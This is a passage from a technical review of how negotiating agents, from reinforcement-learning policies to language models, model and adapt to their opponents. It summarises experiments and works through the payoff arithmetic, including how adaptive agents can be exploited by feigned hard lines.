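A real network has to learn what to store, which is harder in long sessions because the final reward has to influence what the network stored many turns earlier. A transformer keeps all the observations and computes at each turn how much weight to give each one. This lets it compare the replies in rounds 2 and 4 directly, but takes more computation. Transformers also underlie the language models that *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains to bargain.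 Either kind of memory could probably be added to the graph policy without tying it to one negotiation problem, because the memory could read the head node's description at each turn, which is always 256 numbers.

But a memory can only store evidence that the session has produced. To tell a matcher from a hardliner that never concedes, the buyer would have to make a small concession and see whether the seller responds. Suppose this test costs c on average, and using the reply correctly is worth G. If the policy makes the test with probability p and then uses the reply correctly with probability q, its average utility changes by

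p · (qG − c)

With c = 0.03 and G = 0.15, the test lowers the average unless q is above 0.2. Early in training, q is likely to be below that, so PPO makes the test rarer. This leaves little reward for learning to use the reply, because at p = 0.05, raising q from 0 to 1 adds only 0.0075. Training can therefore settle on a policy that never tests its opponent, although always testing and responding correctly would gain 0.12.

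No published negotiation study appears to have compared a recurrent or transformer policy with the same policy without memory. Chang describes an earlier dialogue agent that used four recurrent networks and learned from human negotiations. But the PPO agents in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament between several kinds of negotiating programs, still used an ordinary network with two layers of 64 units, which stores nothing between turns.

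Gaghi provides the closest comparison, with a policy that outputs a number and receives it back at the next turn. Over 50 sessions with each of nine test opponents, it averaged 0.887. A PPO agent given only the utilities of the opponent's last three offers averaged 0.593, and a simple time-dependent conceder averaged 0.855. Memory may explain little of the large gap between the two learned agents, because the stronger agent also received the difference between the two sides' concessions, and the weaker one chose each offer from only 1,000 random outcomes, which Gaghi suspects held it back. Saving the number for later sessions with the same opponent did not improve results further. Gaghi suggests that a recurrent network might suit the task better.

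### Learning to describe the opponent

If the final reward is too weak for a network to learn what to remember, designers can also train it to predict the opponent. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced an early design of this kind, in which one network estimates the value of each action and a second turns the opponent's behaviour into a description that affects those estimates.

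In one version, several "expert" networks each learn the value of every action against one kind of opponent. A gating network uses the description of the opponent to set their weights:

Q(a) = Σ w_k · Q_k(a)

Here Q_k(a) is expert k's estimate for action a, and w_k is the expert's weight. Suppose one expert has learned the buyer's payoffs against a conceder (0.9 for holding firm, 0.6 for conceding) and another has learned them against a hardliner (0 and 0.5). With a weight of 0.7 on the conceder expert, holding firm is worth 0.63 and conceding 0.57, so the buyer holds firm. With a weight of 0.6, the values are 0.54 and 0.56, so it concedes. The choice changes at a weight of 0.625, the same confidence the buyer needed when it chose between these strategies directly.

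Designers can train the second network on rewards alone, or also train it to predict the opponent's next action or overall strategy. The study used competitive games rather than bargaining.

*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a transformer to describe the other agents. The transformer condenses the agent's own observations, actions and rewards into a list of numbers, the embedding, which the policy receives together with the latest observation. During training, a second network predicts the other agents' observations and actions from the embedding. Training adjusts the transformer to reduce the errors in these predictions, so that the embedding holds more information about the other agents. After training, the agent no longer needs the second network or access to the others' private information.

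Wallace and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps and drew the other agents' policies at random for each episode. The four tasks, none of which was a negotiation, were escaping from three pursuers, spreading out with teammates to cover landmarks, cooking soup with a partner, and collecting food alongside another agent that could help or compete.

TransAM matched or beat an agent that could see everything the others observed and did. An earlier method that used a recurrent network for the same kind of reconstruction did about as well, so the training target may matter more than using a transformer. The agent without an opponent model earned moderate to low rewards. Wallace and colleagues state that all their experiments used a recurrent layer. If this agent had one too, its results suggest that memory alone was not enough. But Wallace and colleagues also describe the agent as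 seeing only the current observation and its own last action, so it is unclear how much it could remember.

They also tested altered versions of TransAM on the landmark task, where all scores are negative and a score closer to zero is better:

| Version | Reward | Others' actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one input | −48.94 | 78.7% |
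| Embedding averaged over the episode | −49.37 | 61.7% |
| Reconstructs actions only | −49.93 | 72.1% |

Averaging the embedding lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points but worsened the reward by only about 1%. The version that reconstructed only actions predicted them better than the averaged version but received a lower reward. Another method in the study predicted actions at least as well as TransAM on three of the four tasks but had the lowest rewards on most of them. Similarly, more accurate preference models in negotiation don't reliably lead to better deals.

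In bargaining, an encoder could learn to predict offers from ordinary session records, because both sides see every offer. However, its accuracy could be misleading. Over 40 rounds, the hardline seller with e = 0.2 changes its offer only six times, so a model that always predicts a repetition would be right for 33 of the 39 offers after the first, or 85%, but would miss every concession. Timing is also a difficulty, because TransAM's embedding contained little information about the other agents at the start of an episode and improved later, whereas many negotiators show how they differ only in the last few rounds.

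### Keeping a library of policies

Bayesian policy reuse avoids training one network to handle every opponent. The agent has a library with a policy for each known type of opponent and a record of how well each policy does against each type. It starts with a probability for every type and uses the policy with the highest expected utility. It then revises the probabilities according to the utility u that it earned:

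P(type | u) ∝ P(u | type, policy) · P(type)

How much the agent learns about its opponent depends on the policy it used. Suppose a firm buyer fails to reach a deal in 90% of sessions with hardliners and 10% of sessions with conceders. If it thinks both types are equally likely, one failed session raises the probability of a hardliner from 0.50 to 0.90. A buyer that concedes earns an average of about 0.5 from hardliners and 0.6 from conceders. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a result of 0.5 raises the probability of a hardliner only to 0.62, so this safer policy provides less information about the opponent.

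An agent that learns only from final utilities can't adapt until the next session. It can adapt during a session by applying the same rule to each offer, if it knows how likely each type of opponent is to make that offer.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Learning Against Unknown Opponents for Automated Negotiations*, applied policy reuse to bargaining. Their agent detects which strategy the opponent is using and selects a policy from its library, or learns a new policy if the strategy is new. The agent did better than existing agents in tests against ANAC winners. This is direct evidence from negotiation, but as with Sengupta and colleagues' agent, outperforming other designers' agents doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from switching policies. Learning a new policy by reinforcement learning also normally takes many sessions, so the new policy would mainly help in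 later meetings with the same opponent.

### Using private information in training

In a simulation, the designer knows both utility functions. Renting suggests using this to train the policy to estimate the opponent's utility function as a second task. The training loss would become

L = L_PPO + c · L_u

where L_u measures the error in the estimate and c sets how much it counts. The graph policy has a natural place for such estimates. Each value node could estimate the opponent's rating of that value, and each issue node could estimate the issue's weight. For the seller in the running example, the correct answers include 1 for "3 weeks" and 0.6 for delivery. The policy would get feedback on eight estimates at every turn, compared with one reward for the whole session. In real use it would need only the offers.

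The second task would help the network learn about preferences from the offers. But knowing an opponent's preferences isn't enough to predict when it will concede, and in Hendrikx and colleagues' tests even perfect knowledge of them brought only a small average gain. A policy that needs to recognise strategies might benefit more from learning to predict the opponent's strategy type, one of the targets in the 2016 study. A simulator can supply this label too.

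Renting also suggests training the policy to maximise the sum of both sides' utilities. This would change the policy's goal as well as what it learns about the opponent. He warns that agents designed for joint benefit are easy to exploit, and he presents both ideas as future work. People rarely have preferences as clear and stable as a simulator's utility functions, so estimates learned in simulation may be less accurate for them.

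### Choosing whom to train against

A policy that trains against only one opponent doesn't learn to adapt to others, even if it has a perfect memory, because training rewards only the best response to that opponent. For example, a buyer that trains only against conceders learns to hold firm and earns 0.9. It doesn't learn to identify the seller's type from past offers, because the type never changes during training. If it later meets a hardliner, it still holds firm and earns nothing.

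Kobayashi and Fujita (2025), in *Pre-Trained Models and Fine-Tuning for Negotiation Strategies*, compared policies trained against one opponent with policies trained against many. All of them received only the last two offers from each side and the time, and each handled a single negotiation problem. The researchers then fine-tuned the shared policies, which means that they trained a copy further against each opponent. Averaged over five problems, the utilities were:

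| Training opponents | Separate policy for each | One shared policy | Shared policy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 time-dependent agents | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| The same 7 and 2 tit-for-tat agents | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| The same 9 and 4 ANAC champions | 0.791 | 0.820 | 0.837 |

The shared policies did about as well as the specialists or better, despite their short memory. Each specialist trained for 500,000 steps and each shared policy for 500,000 steps per opponent, whereas training time in Renting and colleagues' third experiment did not grow with the number of opponents. The result fits the suggestion that the graph policy scored low partly because it had less practice against each opponent. But the graph policy also had to handle a new problem in every session, and more than half of the opponents here follow a fixed concession curve, so similar strategies work against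 them.

Averages can hide poor results against individual opponents. On a problem with strongly opposed interests, the policy trained against nine opponents scored only 0.433 against one of the tit-for-tat agents. After fine-tuning against that agent, it scored 0.904. Fine-tuning did not change the inputs, so they already contained enough information to bargain well with this agent. The shared policy had not learned to combine that behaviour with what worked against the other eight.

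Fine-tuning worked less well with unfamiliar, complex opponents. The policies trained on nine simple agents averaged 0.514 after fine-tuning against the four ANAC champions, while policies trained from scratch against the champions, with five times as many steps, averaged 0.631. Even a policy that had trained with two of the champions earned 0 on two of the five problems after fine-tuning against HardHeaded. Fine-tuning also took 100,000 steps, or at least 2,500 sessions with the new opponent. Kobayashi and Fujita write that fine-tuning would have to happen in real time in real negotiations, which they leave to future work.

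Self-play removes the need to collect opponents, because the agent trains against another learning agent. Jurševskis (2022), in *Training a Negotiating Agent through Self-Play*, used separate PPO networks with the same structure for the two sides. He tested the resulting agents against ten student-built agents:

| Training opponents | Agent's utility | Opponent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 0.671 | 0.764 |
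| One self-play opponent | 0.704 | 0.242 |
| Two self-play opponents | 0.743 | 0.425 |
| Five self-play opponents | 0.691 | 0.273 |
| Fixed set and self-play | 0.734 | 0.445 |

Self-play with one opponent raised the agent's utility but cut the share of sessions ending in a deal from 98.8% to 81.2%. Since a failed session counts as 0, the agent's utility averaged about 0.87 per deal, compared with 0.68 after training on the fixed set. The agent had become more like a hardliner, which can raise average utility without any adaptation. The differences in the agent's own utility are also small compared with the variation between repetitions (standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08).

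Jurševskis warns that one network may learn faster and come to dominate the other. In the game of chicken, for example, if one network starts to hold firm, the other learns to give in, and the first then gains nothing from learning when to concede.

Training against a growing population of policies can avoid dependence on a single rival. The method in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a best response to a mixture of policies and draws a new opponent from the mixture for each episode. Suppose the population starts with a policy that always concedes, so the best response is to hold firm. If the next policy trains against an equal mixture of these two, training rewards adaptation from then on, because always conceding earns 0.55 while a policy that can recognise its opponent earns up to 0.70.

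The 2023 method also trains a generative network to guess the hidden state of the game from what the agent has observed. In bargaining, the hidden state could include the opponent's preferences. The agent uses these guesses to search through possible continuations before it acts, so it can reconsider its plan as new offers arrive. However, a population of policies can prepare the agent only for the kinds of behaviour it contains. If every policy concedes according to how much time has passed, the agent still has no reason to test whether an opponent matches its concessions.

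Recorded negotiations are another source of varied opponents. *An Effective Negotiating Agent Framework based on Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) points out that live training data are expensive to collect in many realistic settings. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records instead. *ANOTO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes an offline-to-online approach, in which an agent first learns from records and then improves through live sessions.

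The live stage matters because records contain only opponents' responses to offers that someone actually made. If every recorded buyer held firm against a matcher, the records contain no example of the matcher returning a concession. An agent trained on them could learn to treat the matcher as a hardliner, and it would discover the difference only by conceding in a live session.

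## Language models that understand an opponent but do not bargain better

A language model that negotiates usually receives all the previous offers and messages, in order, at every turn. The matching seller and the clock-driven seller gave the graph policy identical inputs before round 5, but they would give a language model different transcripts. If a language model fails to adapt to its opponent, missing history can't be the reason. Experiments with these models therefore test whether an agent that has the relevant information will use it.

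Konishi and colleagues' results already gave some reason for doubt, since GPT-4.1's direct estimates of preferences were nearly as accurate as the best ones but led to the fewest agreements.

### Telling one side what the other wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) removed the need to estimate preferences. In its experiment, a buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B (2025), negotiated the purchase of a car. The contract had ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent had an additive utility function with random weights. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but they might want the same colour or warranty, or care about different terms. Utility ranged from 0 for an agent's worst permitted contract to 1 for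 its ideal one. The reservation value was also 0, so almost any deal was better than none.

The researchers ran 100 sessions in each of four conditions, in which neither side, only the buyer, only the seller or both sides knew the opponent's priorities. An informed agent saw a list of the opponent's wishes, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt also advised it to exploit the list by demanding something in return for whatever the opponent badly wanted, pushing for terms the opponent cared little about, and leaving the opponent just enough to accept.

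In the table below, the last two columns count a session without a deal as 0 for both sides.

| Who knew the opponent's priorities | Buyer's utility per deal | Seller's utility per deal | Sessions without a deal | Buyer's utility per session | Seller's utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
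| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Giving the buyer information about its opponent changed little, but giving it to the seller raised the buyer's utility per deal by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Such information should have helped the seller.

The seller's loss could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.026. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another model from 2025, telling the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. The evidence that informed sellers lost is weak, so the safer conclusion is that they gained nothing.

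### Counting the failed sessions

The standard errors imply that these utilities exclude failed sessions. If the 22 failures in the seller-only condition counted as 0, the buyer's standard error would be at least 0.038, but the reported figure is 0.015. Cosentino and colleagues don't state beside these results whether failed sessions are included, but they do exclude them in the follow-up experiment.

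When only the seller is informed, including failed negotiations in the averages eliminates the buyer's gain and increases the seller's loss to 0.074. Their combined utility falls from 0.95 to 0.87 per session, although it rises slightly per deal. The per-deal averages may also compare different kinds of sessions, because the failed negotiations were probably harder than the rest.

However, the rise in failures from 13% to 22% may be due to chance. The follow-up experiment repeated the condition in which neither side was informed, and this time only 5% of sessions failed. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate was 11% when neither side was informed and 10% when only the seller was, so the buyer kept its gain of about 0.07 per session. The informed seller did no better than an uninformed one with either model, whether or not failed sessions are counted.

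### Correct beliefs and unrewarded concessions

To check whether the agents had ignored the list, which would explain the result, the researchers used the private reasoning that both models write before each move. Another language model extracted every statement about what the opponent wanted. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the opponent's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. By the middle of a session, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time, much more often than uninformed buyers. Informed sellers improved more slowly.

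This is partly a test of reading, since the answers were in the prompt. But the agents also recognised how they could use the answers. In one session, before any offer, the informed buyer correctly wrote that the seller's top three priorities were a higher price, a sedan and annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value and the down payment, so those were issues the buyer could push on. Even uninformed agents, which had only the conversation to go on, answered better than chance.

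To see whether agents acted on these beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities each time an agent revised its offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f) and g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θ_k) · Δ_k

The first measures concession, where Δ_f is the change in the agent's own offer on term f, and d_f is 1 if the agent believes the opponent wants more of that term and −1 if it believes the opponent wants less. The second, the own gain, is the average change in the agent's favour over the K terms that matter most to it, where θ_k is its weight on term k. If agents traded one term for another, their own gain should be positive when they concede, but it was usually near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side's concessions had the lowest own gain.

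This measure is too strict to be conclusive. Suppose the buyer in the running example moves from a price of 110 with delivery in one week to 100 with delivery in three weeks. With both terms scaled from 0 to 1, the buyer gains 0.5 on price and gives up 1 on delivery, so its own gain is −0.25. Yet the new offer is worth 0.70 to the buyer, up from 0.65, and 0.6 to the seller, up from 0.2. The measure does not account for how much more the buyer cares about price, or for any concession the opponent makes in return at its next turn.

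The final contracts provide better evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. When the seller conceded on the model or the interior, the average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer conceded, so sellers did not get a better price for conceding. Price accounted for only 17% of the buyer's utility, and the terms with named options accounted for more than half, so these concessions were valuable to the buyer.

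Some of this accommodation may come from the instructions. Every agent's prompt emphasised the importance of making a deal and seriously considering reasonable offers, and from turn 16 it also included instructions to converge. But both sides received these instructions, and with Qwen3 only the sellers' offers leaned towards what they thought the opponent wanted, while the buyers' offers leaned away from it. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides made offers that leaned towards what they thought the opponent wanted.

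The final price also had little to do with how much either side cared about price. In the 123 sessions about a sedan, the first price proposed predicted the final price far better than either side's weight on price did. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later offers towards it. But they did not vary the opening price themselves, so the link could have another cause.

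The information did help the agents reach deals closer to the Pareto frontier. In the follow-up experiment, the average distance from the frontier was 0.053 when each side knew the other's priorities, compared with 0.084 when neither did. With DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. So the models found trades that suited both sides, which is also how preference models helped the time-dependent agents in Hendrikx and colleagues' tests, but they didn't use the information to claim more for themselves.

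### A template for trading concessions

The follow-up experiment tested whether the agents only needed more structure. A template required both sides to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a package combining the two before each offer. For informed agents, the distance from the Pareto frontier stayed about the same with the template (0.058 compared with 0.053), and the share of failed sessions rose from 13% to 20%. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear benefit either.

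In one exchange, the buyer offered to adjust the down payment to 15% in return for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was sensible in itself, pairing a concession with a demand, but the seller's reply undid the buyer's proposed trade instead of building on it.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It included the full dialogue and the current offer but not the agent's earlier private reasoning, so the agent had to work out its plan again at every turn. Because both sides used the template, the experiment can't show whether it would help an agent against an opponent without it.

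### Twenty sessions with the same opponent

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues, who also proved that no policy is a best response to every opponent, tested whether an agent can learn to bargain better from the results of many sessions. Two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash haggled over a price in 20 consecutive sessions. Each saw the earlier negotiations, the prices agreed and its own rewards, and was told to reflect on them and improve. The researchers tried all 49 pairings of seven bargaining styles. In most, an agent earned about as much in the last five sessions as in the first five.

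The agents may still have learned something. They were dividing a fixed surplus of 20, so if both had improved equally, neither would have earned more. But a different method did raise an agent's earnings against the same kind of opponent, so they could have learned more.

The method adapts fictitious play, a procedure from game theory. In the original procedure, a player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats these frequencies as a forecast, and picks, with some random variation, the action that does best against it. Over T rounds, the player's total shortfall relative to the best fixed strategy grows no faster than √T, so its average shortfall shrinks towards zero even if the opponent keeps changing. The proof of this bound applies to games with a short list of possible actions and doesn't extend to free text, where the same message almost never occurs twice.

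Liu and colleagues therefore replaced both steps with language models. At each turn, their agent does the following:

1. It reviews the earlier sessions, thinks of five different strategies and writes a candidate move for each.
2. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the session. The agent's ordinary model plays its own side, and a second model plays the opponent, after reading the history and summarising how the opponent behaves.
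3. It makes the move whose simulations earned the highest average reward.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 43 is deciding whether to ask for 61, 56 or 50. In the simulations, the buyer walks away from 61, bargains 56 down to 53, and accepts 50. These outcomes are worth 0, 10 and 7 to the seller, so it asks for 56.

Unlike Buron and colleagues' forecast, the simulated opponent responds to each candidate move, so the agent can compare the simulated results of conceding and holding firm. If the second model is unsure how the opponent would react, it is told to assume the reaction that is best for the agent. This encourages the agent to try moves whose effects it hasn't seen, and the opponent's real response then becomes part of the history.

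### How much a wrong simulation can cost

The choice is only as good as the simulated opponent. Let ε_h be the largest possible error in the probability that the second model gives to any set of responses at turn h. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues prove that

|simulated value − true value| ≤ Σ ε_h

where the sum runs over the opponent's remaining turns. The possible error therefore grows in proportion to the number of turns and doesn't compound. In a session of ten turns, five of them the opponent's, an error of 0.05 per turn could make the estimate wrong by up to 0.25, or 5 of the 20 units at stake in the price game.

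They also state that an agent that plays perfectly against the simulated opponent earns at most Σ ε_h less than the best response to the real one. The correct bound is twice as large, 2 · Σ ε_h, because the model can underestimate one option and overestimate another. Suppose two messages could accompany the same offer, and a deal is worth 1. The real opponent would accept after the first message with probability 0.6 and after the second with probability 0.4, while the model predicts 0.5 for both. The model's error is only 0.1 for each message, but an agent that picks the second earns 0.2 less on average than one that picks the first.

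Even the corrected bound assumes a perfect response to the simulated opponent. The actual agent only picks the best of five candidates and assumes it will play as usual afterwards.

### Results of the simulation method

The table shows how much each method added to the average reward of three models in the price game. The opponent was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which also remembered earlier sessions. Each cell gives the gain as buyer, then as seller.

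| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before each move | +2.0 / −1.5 | −0.4 / +11.2 | not available |
| A model judges the candidates without simulation | +0.7 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +18.1 | −1.8 / +10.6 |
| Simulation within a single response | +0.0 / +1.4 | +2.6 / +11.1 | +0.3 / +5.3 |
| Separate opponent model, candidates sampled independently | −1.2 / +2.8 | +1.6 / +11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
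| Separate opponent model, five different strategies | +3.0 / +2.8 | +10.0 / +18.5 | +4.8 / +14.7 |

Liu and colleagues don't give a unit for these gains. If they are in the same units as the price, the Qwen3 seller's gain of 18.5 is almost the entire surplus of 20. If they are percentages of the surplus, it is only 3.7 units. The table therefore shows how the methods rank but not how large the benefit is.

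The full method came first in all six columns, and in five of the six comparisons in the resource-exchange game. Many of the margins are small compared with the variation between runs, especially for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains also don't come only from the opponent model. The same simulations helped much less when the candidates were sampled independently, which tends to produce similar candidates. For the Qwen3 seller, a model that only judged the candidates did almost as well as the full method.

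Simulation within a single response applies the same idea with less computation. One model lists the candidates, writes out both sides of each imagined negotiation in its chain of thought, and picks the best candidate. This version did worse than the full method in every column above, but the difference varied with the opponent. When Gemini-2.5-Flash was the buyer, the single-response version gained 5.4 against a Llama 3.3 seller, compared with 5.6 for the full method. Against a Qwen3 seller, it gained 2.2, compared with 5.4 for the full method.

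With four candidates, the full method used about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Gemini-2.5-Flash alone, and raising the number of candidates to ten brought little further gain. As the history grew, the simulated opponent agreed more often with the real opponent about which candidate was best. Both games are much simpler than a contract with ten terms, so it is unclear whether simulation would have helped the informed car seller.

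### Learning from what deals turn out to be worth

Agents in the price game know the value of a deal as soon as they make it, but those in *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, October 2026) find out only later. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's imports over five years. The simulation carries out the signed agreements as far as production capacity allows, and scores each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and how far it met its trade targets. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

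An agent instructed to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on average. Kong and colleagues' own agent, TACTIC, reached agreement 85% of the time and averaged 68.8. It stores past deals by how well they worked out and keeps a short profile rating each opponent's trustworthiness, predictability and tendency to concede. An opponent that signs a deal and then delivers too little gets a lower rating, even if its messages were cooperative.

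TACTIC played 20 consecutive five-year simulations against the step-by-step agent. Its average score rose from 58.2 in the first three simulations to 73.2 in the last three. A version that forgot everything between simulations also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. Because that version couldn't learn from earlier simulations, something else must explain its improvement, such as easier conditions later in the series. Memory therefore accounts for about 8 of the 15 points TACTIC gained.

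Only part of that benefit comes from modelling opponents. In a separate test, Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's components one at a time, and the score rose from 51.6 to 68.8. The opponent profiles, added after the memory, accounted for 3.7 points of the 17.2-point gain, though a different order could have given a different figure. The researchers designed both the agent and the simulation, so TACTIC may suit this setting better than others.

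### Training language models to bargain

Unlike simulation and memory, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so the improvement may not carry over to opponents the model didn't train against.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, from April 2026, tested this in haggling over a single price. The researchers first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then applied reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The algorithm plays each problem eight times and makes the moves from the better sessions more likely. They tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which had no part in the training. When a deal was possible and the agents reached one, the smaller model, as buyer, captured the following shares of the surplus:

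| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

The gains from imitation carried over to the unfamiliar opponent, but reinforcement learning erased them against both opponents. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave zero for surplus whether the model walked away from a bad deal or accepted one at a loss. Only a deal could earn more than zero, so the model learned to close deals.

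That fits the larger model's results as a seller. After imitation, its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Sellers at this stage averaged no more than 68% of the surplus per deal in any price range, so the model earned at most 34% per session, compared with 38% before training. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99.0% and the surplus per session to about 40%.

An eagerness to close deals can't explain the smaller buyer's results. After imitation training, that model closed 69.8% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and so captured about 28% of the surplus per session. After reinforcement learning, it would have captured at most 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the surplus it was supposed to raise, possibly because up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available reward points were for correct formatting and consistent offers.

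The same work includes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models without special training. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 77.0% of the surplus per deal as seller and 47.2% as buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded faster than they did. It took 88.4% of the surplus when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. This difference doesn't show that o3 adapted to each buyer, because a seller that treated every buyer alike would also earn more from those that concede quickly. The researchers, however, describe it as discovering how much each buyer is willing to pay.

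### New buyers, and one buyer from a familiar family

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, had more success with reinforcement learning in October. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4 as sellers of contracts with 7 to 10 issues. The training buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the test buyers were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A deal earned the seller its utility and a failed session cost it 0.3, so walking away was never the best choice. Each seller played 1,152 test sessions. The learning rate sets how far each update changes the model, and the researchers tried two settings:

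| Seller (billions of parameters) | Before training | Standard learning rate | Tripled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5 | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 4, 12 | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4, 31 | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 | – | – |

At the tripled rate, sellers of every size improved against buyers they had not trained against. But an average over several buyers can hide a failure to generalise. The smallest seller, trained at ten times the standard rate, gained 0.050 on average. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, and nothing measurable against Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.012). This seller had learned to refuse concessions, which worked against the GPT models.

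Results were weaker on used-car sales, which the researchers had kept out of the training. Only two of the eight gains in the table were clearly above zero there, but with 128 sessions per seller, the test could easily have missed gains of about 0.03. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences in the table may come from chance during training.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra are much newer than the models in the car experiment, but they scored no higher as sellers than the untrained Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters. None of these sellers was told the buyer's priorities, so the scores don't show whether newer models would use that information better.

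The behaviour the sellers learned in training may have little to do with the opponent. Before training, the 31-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 26.0% of sessions. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in 99.7%, usually proposing about six terms. If the buyer had accepted these opening offers unchanged, they would have been worth 0.757 to the seller on average, and the final deals were worth only 0.135 less.

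For the two larger models, 75% to 81% of the improvement came from issues on which the two sides always want opposite things, such as price. At the standard learning rate, most of the improvement was matched by a loss for the buyer. At the tripled rate, the two sides' combined utility also rose, by 0.035 and 0.042.

A seller can make an ambitious first offer without knowing anything about the buyer. Such an offer would be a better fixed strategy, and it could work against unfamiliar buyers because many language models respond to opening offers in similar ways. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test a scripted seller that makes one such offer and waits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on responding to the opponent. Opening offers can't explain every gain, though, because the seller with 4.5 billion parameters improved the most, by 0.089, and it named terms in its first message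 in only 20.7% of sessions.

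## How adaptation can be exploited and how its benefit is measured

Any agent that adapts to its opponent's behaviour gives the opponent a way to influence it, and an opponent that can predict how the agent will adapt can exploit it. For example, an ambitious opening offer works best against an agent that adjusts to it.

### Feigning a hard line

The buyer in the earlier example earns 0.9 by holding firm against a conceder and 0 by holding firm against a hardliner. Conceding earns it 0.6 against a conceder and 0.5 against a hardliner. The seller has the same payoffs. If the buyer recognises that the seller is a conceder, it holds firm and earns 0.9, and the seller earns 0.5. If the seller instead refuses to move until the buyer takes it for a hardliner, the buyer concedes and earns 0.5, while the seller earns 0.9. The pretence moves 0.4 from the buyer to the seller, although the buyer chose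 the best response to the behaviour it saw.

If half of all sellers are conceders and a share f of them pretend, the adaptive buyer averages 0.70 − 0.2f, while a buyer that always concedes averages 0.55 − 0.05f. The value of adapting falls to 0.15(1 − f), which is zero if every conceder pretends.

The buyer could hold firm anyway and hope the seller gives way just before the deadline. If a proportion b of the apparent hardliners are bluffing, holding firm earns 0.9b and conceding earns 0.5, so holding firm is better only if b is above 0.56. With equal numbers of conceders and real hardliners, b can't exceed 0.5, so every conceder can bluff and the buyer will still do better by conceding.

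Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that best-response agents can be exploited because they assume their own behaviour has no effect on their opponent, and so follow without ever trying to lead. One of their test games was chicken, in which each driver gets 3 points if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. According to slides on this work from AT&T Labs-Research, two kinds of learning agent averaged between 2.4 and 2.9 against each other, while a fixed strategy called Bully averaged 3.4 against them and did badly only against a copy of itself.

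A negotiator that takes a hard line over many sessions can gain a reputation for it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* describes the standard result that if a patient player always takes the same action, the others eventually expect it and respond accordingly. Suppose the buyer holds firm for n sessions before it believes the seller. Compared with conceding, the seller loses 0.5 in each of these sessions and gains 0.4 in each later one, so it gains overall if more than 1.25n sessions follow.

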